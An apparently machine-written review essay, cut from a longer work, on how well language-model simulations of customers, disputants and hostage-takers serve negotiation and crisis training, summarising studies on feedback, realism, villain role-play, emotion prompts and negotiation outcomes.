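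The researchers counted someone as reliably improved only if the gain was larger than measurement error would normally produce. With practice alone, 2.9 percent improved and 1.6 percent got worse, about what chance would give. The share who improved rose to 9.0 percent with the videos, 21.6 percent with the coach and 26.3 percent with both, so even with a coach most people did not change reliably.

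The same model, GPT-4o, played the person in trouble, the coach and the judge, and the coach taught the behaviours that the judge scored. To check the scores against human judgment, the researchers showed pairs of conversations to 150 other people and asked which would make the person in trouble feel more heard. These raters agreed with the judge 73 percent of the time when the scores differed by 5 points and 93 percent when they differed by 10. This is better validation than most such studies have. But the average gain from coaching was only 2.9 points. Kumar and colleagues put agreement for a gap of that size at about two thirds, though their figures for larger and smaller gaps suggest it is nearer 60 percent.

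The videos, which together lasted a minute and a half and required no AI, produced more than half of the coach's average gain. They were as good as the coach at stopping people from giving advice. A police department that wants its officers to give less advice might start with a video.

Bargaining has fewer results of this kind. In March 2025 the Program on Negotiation (2025), a research centre at Harvard Law School, convened researchers on AI and negotiation. One system presented there, ACE, bargains with students and then points out their mistakes, using a list its developers drew up from transcripts of MBA students negotiating. In an experiment with two consecutive negotiations, students who received ACE's feedback improved significantly more than those who received other feedback or none. ACE was presumably the opponent both times, which would put this result on the second rung too. An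 MIT team used simulated negotiations to test students before and after an ordinary three-day course, so the students' improvement is evidence for the course rather than for simulated practice.

### Rehearsal and the live opponent

Shaikh, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Rehearsal*, took the next step and tested trainees against a live person. Their system lets someone practise an argument with a simulated customer, boss or colleague. It relies on a theory of disputes called Interests-Rights-Power, which sorts what people say by how they try to get their way. Two flatmates quarrelling about noise can illustrate the three main categories:

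- **Interests:** "You get up at six and I work nights. How could we both get some sleep?"
- **Rights:** "The lease says quiet after ten."
- **Power:** "One more party and I'll get the landlord to throw you out."

According to the theory, threats provoke threats and appeals to rules provoke more appeals to rules, so a dispute in which both sides keep using them seldom ends well. Talking about what each side needs can break the pattern. The full scheme has eight strategies in three groups. Interests, proposals, concessions and positive expectations are cooperative, rights and power are competitive, and facts and remarks about procedure are neutral.

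Rehearsal uses the scheme to steer GPT-4. When the trainee sends a message, the model labels it with one of the eight strategies, chooses a strategy for the opponent's reply, and then writes the reply. A separate score from 1 to 5 estimates how likely the conflict is to calm down. It starts at 1, and earlier scores stay in the prompt so that the opponent's anger carries over from one message to the next. The system also suggests and scores other messages the trainee could have sent, and a fast-forward button shows how the opponent would have answered them. If the conversation goes badly, the trainee can start again.

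Without the extra steps, GPT-4 started offering solutions early, even to a user who had offered none. When the system kept the score but skipped the choice of strategy, the opponent stayed angry whatever the user did. Two of the researchers, who did not know which version had written each reply, ranked the full system closest to how an expert would play the part.

For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 40 people from an online work platform. All watched a four-minute lecture on the theory and had a written summary of the strategies. Half also practised with Rehearsal on three scenarios. Everyone could spend up to 25 minutes on training. They then took a quiz and had a text argument, ten messages each, on a scenario they had not seen. One of the researchers played the opponent without knowing which training each participant had received. The participants knew they were writing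 to a real person.

In this argument, the practice group referred to interests 3.0 times and made 2.9 proposals on average, while the lecture group averaged 1.5 for each. The practice group used power 1.0 times, compared with 2.9 for the lecture group, and hardly ever appealed to rights, which the lecture group did 0.5 times. The practice group did not make significantly more concessions. It scored 13.8 out of 20 on the quiz and the lecture group scored 11.3, a difference that could be due to chance. Practice seems to have changed what people did more than what they could name. But two people who had practised mentioned interests only once each, and one explained that after such a rude opening "I did not want them to get their way".

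This is better evidence than another simulated chat could provide, because a person read each message and decided how to answer. But the confederate followed rules: open aggressively, retaliate against threats, and give way if the participant kept cooperating. These rules came from the same theory that steered the simulated opponent, so the participants' success is weaker evidence of how they would do with people who do not fit the theory. A man who has already decided to die may not become cooperative when someone asks about his interests. Shaikh and colleagues exclude conflicts in which one side will not change its position, and those too dangerous to engage in.

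The researchers also counted moves rather than outcomes, so the experiment shows that trained participants threatened less, but not that more of their disputes ended in an agreement both sides could accept. The lecture group did not practise with anyone, so the experiment cannot show whether 25 minutes of practice with a fellow student would have worked as well. The researchers tested everyone straight after training, so it is also unknown how long the effect lasts.

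### The missing field results

The closest evidence to a field result comes from NegotiAge, a training programme for people who look after an elderly relative. An AI agent plays the older adult, a sibling or a doctor. Jeanne Brett, who helped develop the Interests-Rights-Power theory, described the programme to the Program on Negotiation meeting. Her team randomly assigned 124 caregivers to complete between one and four exercises. Three months later, the caregivers still knew more about the theory than before the training, 74 percent said they had used the training in their caregiving, and 42 percent said they had used it elsewhere.

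A three-month follow-up is unusually long for this field. But the caregivers were reporting on themselves, and nobody asked the doctor or the sibling. All the caregivers had practised, and all had also received videos and a planning document. The agent may not have been a language model in today's sense. Brett's summary describes it as one, but it came from IAGO, a platform that had hosted negotiation competitions since 2017.

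None of these studies followed trainees into real crises, which would be very hard in hostage negotiation. Suppose that 5 percent of incidents end in a death, as Miller's figure implies, and that better training would halve this. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 900 incidents handled by negotiators with the new training and 900 handled by others. The FBI database that Neller and colleagues analysed grew by about 200 incidents a year, so a trial that included every new incident would still take about nine years.

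Emergency call centres are a much better place than sieges to start testing whether simulated practice helps in the field, because dispatchers take calls all day and the centres record them. A centre like Nashville's could give half of a training class extra simulated calls, then compare how quickly each half gets a correct address from real callers in its first month.

### Diplomats and humanitarian negotiators

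Diplomats have begun to build their own practice partners. In autumn 2025, ten teams at the US State Department spent six hours making AI tools for their own training problems. Kruchoski (2026), a former State Department official, reports in *Leading from the Edge* that they finished ten usable tools, including chatbots for negotiation training. The teams needed no software developers and used programs the department already owned, which shows how cheap it has become to make a simulated counterpart. The six-hour event could not test whether the chatbots teach anyone to negotiate.

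A related tool, ADST's *Negot[AI]tor*, won first place at a 2025 hackathon, apparently the same one. It draws on interviews with retired diplomats and the department's published historical records to suggest strategies and help users anticipate responses. It is closer to an adviser than an opponent, and its makers describe it as still in testing. Digital Watch's *Networking Session #26 Transforming Diplomacy for a Shared Tomorrow* reports that German officials have also described a system for young diplomats to practise argumentation. These reports show only that the tools exist, so they do not yet reach the bottom rung.

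Aid workers negotiate too, for instance with armed groups that control the road to a town that needs food. Ma, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models for Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation*, interviewed 13 of these frontline negotiators. They showed each one a video in which GPT-4 used an anonymised case to fill in a standard planning form covering what each side demands, how it reasons and what it ultimately cares about.

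The negotiators wanted help reading their case material, which comes as piles of interviews, meeting notes and old documents. They also wanted new arguments and alternative plans. "I just don't want to let my brain be single minded", one of them said. They worried that confidential details might leak to the company that runs the model, with consequences for people in danger. They also worried that its output might reflect a Western view of disputes in Nigeria or Myanmar or contain invented facts, and that donors might object to its use. Some also feared that negotiators would stop doing their own analysis, or that automation would miss the human part of the work, much of which is travelling and meeting people.

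None of the interviewees had tried a simulated counterpart, so the interviews cannot show whether they would want one. Several of their worries would still apply, perhaps more strongly. Simulating a militia commander realistically requires a detailed brief, and the most useful details are confidential. A local colleague can spot and correct a Western bias in a written summary, but in a simulation the bias would shape how the commander reacts, and a trainee who had never met such a man might assume that real commanders react that way.

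Later work with 32 frontline negotiators, also presented at the Program on Negotiation meeting, found that tools for exploring a case and the risks of each option helped them more than tools that recommend a strategy. A simulated counterpart could help in the same way if negotiators treat its answers as possibilities to prepare for rather than as forecasts.

### Why feedback may matter more than the simulated person

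A trainee can learn from a counterpart only what the counterpart reacts to. The simulated patients in the counselling trial had instructions to resist suggestions, and both groups of trainees made fewer poor ones. The patients did not respond any differently to empathetic remarks, and the trainees without feedback gradually stopped making them. Louie, Shah and colleagues suggest that the patients' reactions probably explain both changes, which fits the results well.

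Even what the simulated patients did teach may have been slightly wrong. One participant noticed that they kept politely declining advice, whereas real people would call it a good idea just to end the discussion. A counsellor trained on open resistance may not be ready for false agreement. This matters in crisis negotiation, where a subject can promise to come out and then stay inside.

A counterpart's reaction also shows that a sentence failed, but not what would have been better. After practice, people in the group without feedback still tended to see themselves as problem-solvers, and some reported rephrasing the same solution to persuade the patient. People in the group with feedback had seen alternatives, and those who had seen more examples of strong empathy showed more empathy in the final chat. There was no such link for questions or reflections.

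Feedback can also cause problems. A participant who received suggestions on six of seven replies began to feel that nothing would ever be right for the AI, and worried about turning into a "generic text counselor". Others noticed that the feedback contradicted itself or ignored what the patient had already said. Asking trainees to compare replies and revise their own may help. In the psychotherapy course, students who saw an AI alternative next to their own reply rewrote the reply in 15 of 17 cases, and ten of those rewrites mixed the two versions instead of copying the AI. But students completed only 18 percent of these detailed reflections, with or without AI feedback, so the 17 cases come from times when they were more willing to do the exercise.

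These trials, however, varied the feedback and kept the simulated person the same. None compared what people learned from a crude counterpart and a lifelike one when the feedback was equal. A simulated patient who opened up after an empathetic remark might have prevented the fall in empathy without any coach. The evidence supports adding feedback to existing simulated counterparts, but it doesn't show whether a department that can fund only one improvement should choose the feedback or the counterpart.

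### The case for an imperfect partner

Without a simulated counterpart, many trainees would get very little practice. The students in *Learning Through Simulation* attend an online programme, and their only live practice is one skills class and a five-day residency. A small police department may have one negotiator and nobody who can play the subject convincingly. The relevant comparison for these trainees is with a lecture, and practice did better than a lecture in Rehearsal's trial. None of these trials compared simulated counterparts with skilled role-players, which is the comparison that matters for a department that already has them.

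The simplest advantage of a simulated counterpart is that trainees can practise more. A student in the Los Angeles course speaks for a few minutes in a two-hour class, while participants in Rehearsal could work through three conflicts in 25 minutes. Each extra conversation costs little and takes no colleague away from other work. The scenarios also need to vary, because a trainee who repeats the same one will learn its plot. Shaikh and colleagues noticed that their simulated conflicts were more alike than they first seemed, though people who practised for less than half an hour probably did not.

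A simulated counterpart also lets people fail. An officer can deliberately use one of the "felonies" from the Los Angeles outline, hear the answer, and go back to try another sentence, all without a sergeant watching. Several of the counselling students said they were less anxious because nobody was judging them, and people who are less afraid of looking foolish may try things they would otherwise avoid. This advantage doesn't require much realism, as long as the trainee doesn't take the simulated answer as proof of what a real subject would have said.

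The imperfections still influence what people practise. Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht (2026), in *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training*, had novice counsellors talk to fellow students and to clients played by Mixtral, an open-weight model, and found both similarities and differences in how they communicated. *Learning Through Simulation* cites work by the same group in which simulated clients explained their problems quickly and in an orderly way, so the counsellors mostly summarised facts. Human clients needed more help to identify their problems. Someone who practises only with such simulated clients gets little experience of drawing a story out of a person who can hardly tell it, which a negotiator may spend hours doing on the phone with a barricaded man.

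Instructors can limit the damage by dividing the exercise between chatbots and people. At MIT, students in two negotiation courses prepared with a chatbot and consulted others that played the people their character answered to. They then negotiated with one another in six-person role-plays, in which the participants wanted different things. The chatbots took over the parts of the exercise that are tedious to staff.

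## Whether simulated people talk and react like real ones

Simulated clients who explain their problems too neatly also appear outside counselling. The most thorough measurement of the differences between simulated and real people comes from customer service, where conversations are short and carry little risk. Researchers can give the same task to hundreds of people and to a language model, and compare what they type.

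### The same errands, run by people and by models

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, used τ-bench, a test for AI customer-service agents. Each task describes a customer's errand, such as returning an air purifier or changing a flight, and the agent must handle it within the company's rules. Normally a language model plays the customer. Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people to play the customers in all 165 tasks, and had 31 language models play them too. The agent was always GPT-5.2, so that only the customers differed.

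They compared the customers' behaviour on four dimensions:

- **Communication style:** how long and how polite the customer's turns are, and how much their length varies.
- **Information pattern:** how much the customer gives away at once, for example in the first two turns.
- **Clarification:** how often the customer expresses doubt or certainty, asks questions or objects to them.
- **Error reaction:** how often the customer shows emotion, accuses the agent or tries another approach.

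Programs count most of these features with word lists and text patterns. For each feature, the Dice coefficient then compares the simulator's rate with the human one:

Dice = 100 × 2 × (smaller rate) / (sum of the two rates)

GPT-4o used a polite expression such as "please" or "thanks" in 49.0 percent of its turns, and people did so in 15.3 percent. The politeness score is therefore 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or 47.6. GPT-4o scored only 6.7 on short turns, because people wrote three words or fewer in 29.0 percent of their turns and GPT-4o did so in 1.0 percent.

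Each dimension's score is the average over its features. The User-Sim Index averages six scores: the four dimension scores, one for how closely the agent's success rate with simulated customers follows its success rate with people, and one for how closely the simulated customers' ratings of the agent match human ratings. The human participants were in three separate groups, so Zhou and colleagues could also compare people with people, which gave an index of 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

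| Who played the customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | User-Sim Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 71.2 |
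| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.6 | 71.9 | 46.6 | 44.9 | 59.2 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is far more capable than Gemini 2.0 Flash, but its index is 13 points lower. OpenAI's newer models tended to resemble people more than its older ones, but in the other families general ability poorly predicted resemblance. Four models that their developers had fine-tuned to imitate users or characters scored between 46.9 and 67.2, so fine-tuning does not guarantee fidelity either.

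In one transcript, the agent opened the wrong flight booking, and the person answered "No" and then wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. On the same task, the customer played by GPT-4o apologised for not knowing which booking was right and asked the agent to add three bags to the one it had found. In the air purifier task, the person typed a bare name and postcode, got the login details wrong, and took eight turns. GPT-4o's customer gave everything in full sentences and finished in three. Such customers are easier to serve, and the agent succeeded in more tasks with most general-purpose simulators than the 63.6 percent it managed with people.

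The index heavily penalises simulators for missing rare behaviour. If people do something in 1 percent of their turns and a simulator never does it, the simulator scores zero for that feature, which is lower than GPT-4o's score for being polite three times as often as people. All the error reactions are fairly rare, so a handful of turns can change their scores substantially. In a smaller test on 50 tasks, people and GPT-5-mini with its ordinary prompt both used emotional words in 1.3 percent of their turns, so the claim that simulated customers lack frustration rests more on the examples than on this count. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that they counted reactions over the whole conversation, not only after the agent made a mistake.

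Most of the features are also averages, so a simulator could score well even if its 165 customers all behaved like the average person. A trainee who met them would learn very little about how people differ.

### A dispute about a jersey

*Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) uses a dispute in which both sides start out offended, which is closer to a crisis negotiation than a customer's routine request is. A buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a terminally ill nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The seller insists it was exactly as advertised, and each has posted an insulting review of the other. They argue by text message about a refund, the reviews and an apology.

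The human data were 248 such disputes between pairs of people. Kwon and colleagues generated 250 disputes with each of four models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In each dispute, a model argued with a copy of itself. The researchers gave each side a list of which issues to prioritize and a personality described by 15 adjectives, some modified by "a bit" or "very". They sampled the personalities to match the overall distribution among the human participants.

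The measures account for the fact that human disputes also differ from each other. To compare strategy, Kwon and colleagues sorted what each side wrote into the Interests-Rights-Power categories that Rehearsal also uses. They then scored how much the proportions of these categories differed between two conversations, from 0 (identical) to 1. Pairs of human disputes differed by 0.127 on average. The strategy gap is the difference between this figure and the average for pairs of one human and one simulated dispute. It was 0.018 for Claude and between 0.102 and 0.125 for the other three models.

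A classifier scored the anger in each message from 0 to 1. The average over a dispute was about 0.29 for people. Adding the reported gaps to that figure gives about 0.47 for GPT-4.1 and 0.65 for Claude, with the other two models slightly above GPT-4.1. The models' anger also varied less between disputes, both in its level and in how it changed over time, whereas some people stayed calm throughout and others began furious and cooled down. The models were much closer to people in their choice of words. When GPT-4.1 played both sides, the two sides picked up each other's wording almost exactly as much as two people do.

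Claude was the most humanlike of the four models in strategy but the least humanlike in anger, and GPT-4.1 was nearly the reverse. A designer choosing the most realistic model for a simulated subject first has to decide which kind of realism the exercise needs.

The anger scores may be unreliable. In a dispute that Claude generated, the buyer thanks the seller for offering to remove his review, adds that the apology still matters, and says that a refund is unnecessary. The classifier scored this 0.87 for anger, but it gave only 0.15 to the seller's flat refusal to apologise for delivering what he had advertised. Most readers would find the refusal at least as angry. The same classifier scored the human messages, but its errors may not affect both sets equally, because the models write long, complete sentences that keep restating the grievance. This habit may explain some of the models' higher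 anger scores.

The strategy labels, which GPT-4.1 assigned, are less doubtful. They were correct 81 percent of the time in a sample that people checked. The human annotators first tried to label messages from scratch but disagreed too often, so they switched to marking a model's labels as correct or incorrect. People more readily agree with a label they are shown than choose the same one on their own.

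### Too polite and too angry

Zhou and colleagues found that simulated people were too nice, while Kwon and colleagues found that they were too angry. The two studies used different measures, but the prompts probably explain most of the contradiction. The τ-bench prompt describes an errand and leaves the customer's manner largely open, so the model's replies default to the manner of an assistant. The jersey prompt includes a dying child and an exchange of insults, and the model's replies then stay aggrieved more consistently than people's do. A person given the same story may get bored or decide that a fictional jersey isn't worth arguing about.

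Some direct evidence shows that prompts can push behaviour past the human level. Zhou and colleagues rewrote the customer prompt for GPT-5-mini to correct the faults they had found, instructing the model to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, polite turns fell from 44 to 28 percent, compared with 11 percent for people. But turns expressing uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 percent, compared with 6 percent for people. Emotional words became rarer, although the new prompt was meant to increase frustration. The User-Sim Index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was one prompt for one model, and a better prompt may work, but writing instructions to correct the simulator's known faults was evidently not enough to fix them.

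*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that another team found the same kind of exaggeration and called it "directive amplification". Models given written instructions about a user's behaviour overdid that behaviour, some more than others. One of Zhou's transcripts shows a mild case. A person who wanted to exchange a luggage set asked, a little hesitantly, whether that was possible. On the same task, the customer played by GPT-4o wondered aloud whether he was cursed with bad luck and said he was crossing his fingers.

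*Position* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review of attempts to simulate human research subjects, traces both the agreeableness and the sameness to how developers train assistants. Training rewards answers that users like, and users like assistants to be positive and obliging. Learning to predict text, and then to please the typical user, also favours typical answers over unusual ones. The sameness appears even in games without conversation. In one, each player asks for between 11 and 20 points and receives that number, plus 20 more if it is exactly one less than the opponent's request. Language models almost always asked for 19 or 20, while people's choices varied much more, with a median of 17.

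Anthis and colleagues suggest asking the model to predict, as an expert, what a certain person would do, instead of asking it to be that person. The designer of Ray, the barricaded factory worker, could easily test this. The prompt would ask what a man in Ray's position is likely to answer, and the program would read that answer aloud as Ray's.

For training, sameness may be a worse fault than exaggeration. A department can tone down a simulated subject who shouts too much, but it will have more trouble noticing that all twenty subjects calm down in the same way. Trainees who practise with them will be unprepared for a man who gets quieter as he becomes more dangerous.

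### Whether models can play a villain

Some of the people a negotiator deals with lie and manipulate. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, suspected that models trained to be honest and harmless would play such people badly. They took 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels, and asked 18 models (counting some twice, in ordinary and reasoning modes) to play them in a given scene. The levels, from best to worst, are paragons such as Jean Valjean, flawed but good characters, egoists, and villains such as Joffrey in *Game of Thrones*.

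An LLM judge looked for moments when the performance did not fit the character and rated each from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score was

S = 5 − 0.5 × D − 0.1 × M + 0.15 × T

where D is the sum of these ratings, M is the largest of them and T is the number of turns the character speaks. A single fault rated 4 costs 2.4 points, and the character would need 16 turns to earn them back. Paragons scored 3.21 on average, flawed but good characters 3.14, egoists 2.71 and villains 2.62. The models had most trouble at the step from good people with faults to selfish ones, and outright malice made the scores only slightly worse.

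The examples are more useful than the averages for designing simulated subjects. In one scene, a cunning queen tries to charm her way into the tower of a suspicious king. GLM-4.6, a Chinese open-weight model that did best at playing villains, wrote a wary conversation full of small provocations. Claude Opus 4.1 had the queen call the king an "arrogant fool" and the king explode with rage. Yi and colleagues found that models often fail in this way, replacing manipulation with plain aggression. A negotiator who practised with such a subject would learn to calm people who shout but would not learn to recognise lies told politely.

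Safety training is less clearly the cause than the paper suggests. The explanation fits the results for Claude models, which have a reputation for strong safety training and ranked between 10th and 16th at playing villains, although people rated them among the best for general conversation. But Yi and colleagues did not compare the same model before and after safety training. They also had no human benchmark, and villains may simply be harder to play, for novelists and actors too. The penalties for individual traits don't quite fit the explanation. Safety training doesn't discourage loyalty, yet among villains the judge took off more for failures to portray "loyal" (3.74, in only 23 cases) than for "manipulative" (3.39) or "cruel" (3.33).

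More recent work makes the explanation even more doubtful. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) asked models to judge a person's motives instead of acting them out. In the scenario, a doctor reports a colleague for billing an insurer for treatments the colleague never gave. People suspected that the doctor acted partly out of self-interest or a wish to harm the colleague. Four current models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, all suspected this less than people did and gave the doctor more credit for wanting to help others.

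People given a similar story about an insurance employee could describe his motives in their own words. Depending on whom he told, 8.5 to 16.3 percent of them mentioned a wish to hurt or embarrass his colleagues. Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google, mentioned such a motive in at most 1 percent of its answers. When Wu and Shi added one sentence that gave the employee a grudge, that share rose to between 55 and 93 percent. Nobody tested the version with the grudge on people, so it is unknown whether they would mention such a motive less often than the model did.

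If safety training only kept suspicions of malice out of Gemma's answers, its internal activity should still show traces of them. Wu and Shi trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read motives from that activity, and found about as little malice there as in the model's ratings. The version of Gemma from before its assistant training showed no more. The probes can only detect motives that the model encodes in a simple way, and judging a whistleblower is a different task from playing a hostage-taker. But for this task at least, Gemma does not seem to contain an accurate picture of human spite that its answers leave out, and spite starts to figure in its judgments when the text supplies a reason.

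This helps designers, because they can supply the reason. Ray's dismissal letter gives him one. If the brief describes a subject only as hostile and manipulative, the model has much less to work with and may well play him like the shouting king.

Most subjects in crisis negotiation are not villains. Vecchi and colleagues described people whose ways of coping had failed. Such people are closer to the flawed but good characters that models play tolerably well. Models' weakness at playing villains matters most in simulating the minority who take hostages as part of a plan.

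### What the word "angry" does to a bargainer

Many simulated counterparts are given their emotion as a word or sentence in the prompt. In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) tested what such a label changes besides tone. They had buyers and sellers, played by the same model, haggle over 350 real products. Each side was angry, fearful, sad, surprised, happy or neutral, and they tested all 36 combinations on five models.

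| Buyer's emotion | Ended in a deal | Ended when the buyer refused | Average length (turns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.4% | 87.2% | 6.1 |
| Fear | 3.5% | 54.9% | 13.9 |
| Sadness | 6.4% | 59.1% | 11.8 |
| Surprise | 13.1% | 55.7% | 12.7 |
| Neutral | 15.3% | 56.9% | 10.6 |
| Happiness | 28.9% | 30.3% | 13.6 |

The remaining negotiations ran out of turns. All the deal rates look low because Luca and colleagues set the buyer's budget below what the seller had paid for the product in half of the runs, to test whether the agents would refuse. Even a buyer and seller who negotiated perfectly could reach a deal in only half of the runs. In the other half, the buyer's budget was 20 percent above the shop price, but angry buyers refused almost everything in those runs too.

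They did so while sellers were lowering the price, by about 13 percent of the shop price per round for angry buyers and by less than 5 percent for happy ones. *EmoMAS* (2026) notes that people in a negotiation may show anger to signal determination, and the simulated sellers gave way as if they had received that signal. A person who used anger in this way would presumably take the better price, but the simulated buyers almost never did.

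The prompt also included a short instruction for each emotion, and the one for anger ("resist aggressive discount requests") suits a seller better than a buyer. The instruction was not the main cause, because deal rates were nearly the same with the label alone. *EmoDistill* (2026) explains that choosing anger does not determine whether the next message will contain a credible refusal, a sensible counter-offer or an unjustified ultimatum. A person is usually angry about something and can still pursue other aims. The label gives the model an emotion without an aim, and the model seems to respond as if it had been told not to agree.

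No people took part in the bargaining, so the results cannot show how much these buyers differed from real angry customers. All five models are also old now, though the newer ones include Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, but the pattern was the same in all of them. Without an emotion label, bargaining models can err in the other direction. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) summarises an experiment in which models made cautious offers that the other side usually accepted, while people made tougher offers and got more refusals.

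This is a reason to separate a simulated hostage-taker's emotion from his decision to come out, as Ray's designer did. If the language model also made that decision, the word "furious" in its prompt might keep Ray inside whatever the trainee said. The trainee would then conclude that his listening had failed, even though nothing he said could have worked.

### The people in the comparison

The human participants in these comparisons were mostly acting too. Zhou's were online workers in the United States who read a description of a customer and played him. Kwon's disputants had never bought or sold the jersey, and may have been less angry than people with a real sick nephew. If so, the models are closer to real disputants in anger than they appear. Stokoe found that recordings of real police interviews differ from training interviews, so a simulator that matched role-players perfectly could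 still be wrong about real subjects, though no more so than the role-players.

Zhou and colleagues also used an LLM judge to remove sessions in which participants had role-played badly or answered the survey carelessly. This was sensible, since some online workers do as little as possible. But real customers can be careless and confused too, so the filter may have removed behaviour that belonged in the comparison.

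The participants also knew they were typing to a machine, and the screen showed them some of its intermediate steps. People may not bother to say "please" to a program. A simulated subject has to talk like someone on the phone to a human officer, and nobody has used the same word lists to measure how polite such a caller is. The caller may also be drunk, exhausted or afraid of dying, and no participant in either experiment was under comparable strain. Hasan and colleagues used footage of real confrontations, but they mainly tested single replies, which reveal little about how a person's mood changes over an hour.

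### Tests of newer models

Zhou's newest simulators were models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Kwon's were older. Several generations of models have come out since, and the first results for them do not suggest that the problem has gone away. Phan and colleagues, most of them at Meta, ran τ-bench with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash as customers. The agent succeeded in 82.4 to 84.4 percent of tasks when these models played the customer, compared with 63.6 percent when people did.

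Part of that difference may be an artefact. Phan and colleagues describe the agent as GPT-5.5, but 63.6 percent is exactly the figure Zhou and colleagues obtained with people and the older GPT-5.2. If Phan's team reused that figure, a better agent would account for some of the gap. They also had an interest in the result, because they were introducing their own fine-tuned simulator. Still, small Qwen models without such fine-tuning made the same tasks about 15 points harder than people did, which again shows that a simulator can err in either direction.

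Simulated users of search engines are still too wordy. *AutoSim* (2026) reports 37.5 words per message from a simulated searcher and 12.8 from real ones. The researchers tried an instruction to be terse, repeated revision and examples of real messages, but a classifier could still tell the simulated sessions from real ones. It scored at least 0.85, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

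Current models also differ in how they release information. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a model plays a user with a list of requirements for a piece of software. GPT-5.5 revealed them a few at a time, as the designers intended, while Claude Opus 4.7 revealed them in larger groups. With the same coding agent, the conversation took about 13 exchanges with GPT-5.5 and 7 with Opus 4.7. If the model playing Ray were replaced, he might similarly mention his daughter in the second minute instead of the twentieth, even with the same brief.

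The newer tests included no desperate or violent characters, so the older results on disputes remain the closest evidence for crisis training. Agreement among several models running the same scenario is a weak substitute for human data, because the models can share errors. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six models answer 60 opinion survey questions as people from 12 countries and compared their answers with those of real respondents. Fifty-eight percent of the variance in their errors was common to all six, and comparing the models with one another cannot reveal an error they share. Surveys are not conversations, but most of these models have had similar assistant training, so if all six have Ray calm down after the third kind sentence, they may all be wrong about how a real man would react.

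## Whether simulated negotiations end the way real ones do

A simulated counterpart can give realistic replies throughout a conversation that still ends differently from a real one. Suppose that a real man in Ray's position has a 2 percent chance of hanging up for good each time the officer speaks, while the simulated Ray never hangs up. Someone comparing single replies would hardly notice the difference, because it affects only one reply in fifty. Over 40 exchanges, though, the real man would have a 55 percent chance of hanging up (1 − 0.98^40).

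The *outcome distribution* is how often encounters end in each possible way, such as surrender, stalemate or violence. It matters in crisis training because the officer's job is to influence the ending. A trainee whose simulated subjects always surrender has no reason to learn the signs that talking is failing. If they never surrender, he may decide that talking is useless and ask for the assault team too early. The reasons for an ending matter too. If Ray surrenders as often as real men do, but only because the officer recited enough validating sentences, the trainee still learns the wrong lesson.

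### Five parties and a deadline

*Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) distinguishes two jobs a language model can do in a negotiation: a *solver* finds the best move, while a *sampler* behaves as people plausibly would. That includes conceding late, misjudging one's own strength, settling for a poor deal and sometimes failing to agree at all. A strong chess program is a solver, but someone preparing to play a nervous beginner needs a sampler to practise with, as does a police department that wants a Ray.

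To test models as samplers, Andric had five agents, all played by the same model, negotiate a regulation. In the first scenario, a financial regulator and four interested parties discuss limits on trading by banks. The second is the same except that the industry presents a united front. In the third, the parties decide whose electricity to cut first in an emergency. Each agent has a private brief with ranked aims and points it must not give up. On each turn, an agent makes one of five moves (support, oppose, concede, counter or exit) and gives a short reason. After 15 turns, about three per agent, the regulator decides whatever is still open.

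A fixed rule then classifies the ending from the last ten moves. The ending is a compromise if at least three of those moves are concessions and at least two parties made them. It is a consensus if at least eight of the moves express support or make a concession, and every move in the final round does so. The rule does not check whether the parties accepted the same terms, so it can count an ending as an agreement when they did not.

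Andric ran each scenario 15 times per model and condition. The table combines the results from the three scenarios, so each number is out of 45 negotiations.

| Agreements reached | Ordinary prompt | With reasoning mode | With the agents' own notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0 | 0 | 43 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | no such mode | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

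Without notes, 314 of 315 negotiations ended without agreement. Reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem privately before it answers, produced no agreements, though it made some negotiations look much healthier. In the electricity scenario, DeepSeek's agents softened their positions in 14 of the 15 runs, and no two runs followed the same sequence of moves. A few of these transcripts would probably pass for lively bargaining, but in every run at least one party was still rejecting a core demand at the end, most often the utilities' demand to recover their costs. GPT-5.2 with reasoning showed no such variety and made a counter-proposal in all 675 of its turns. When Andric later gave DeepSeek more room to reason, 2 of 45 runs ended in agreement.

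The notes that changed this had five headings, with at most five sentences under each: the agent's own concessions, the others' concessions, the current state, its assessment of its opponents and the open issues. The agent updated them before each move. With these notes, 141 of 180 negotiations ended in agreement.

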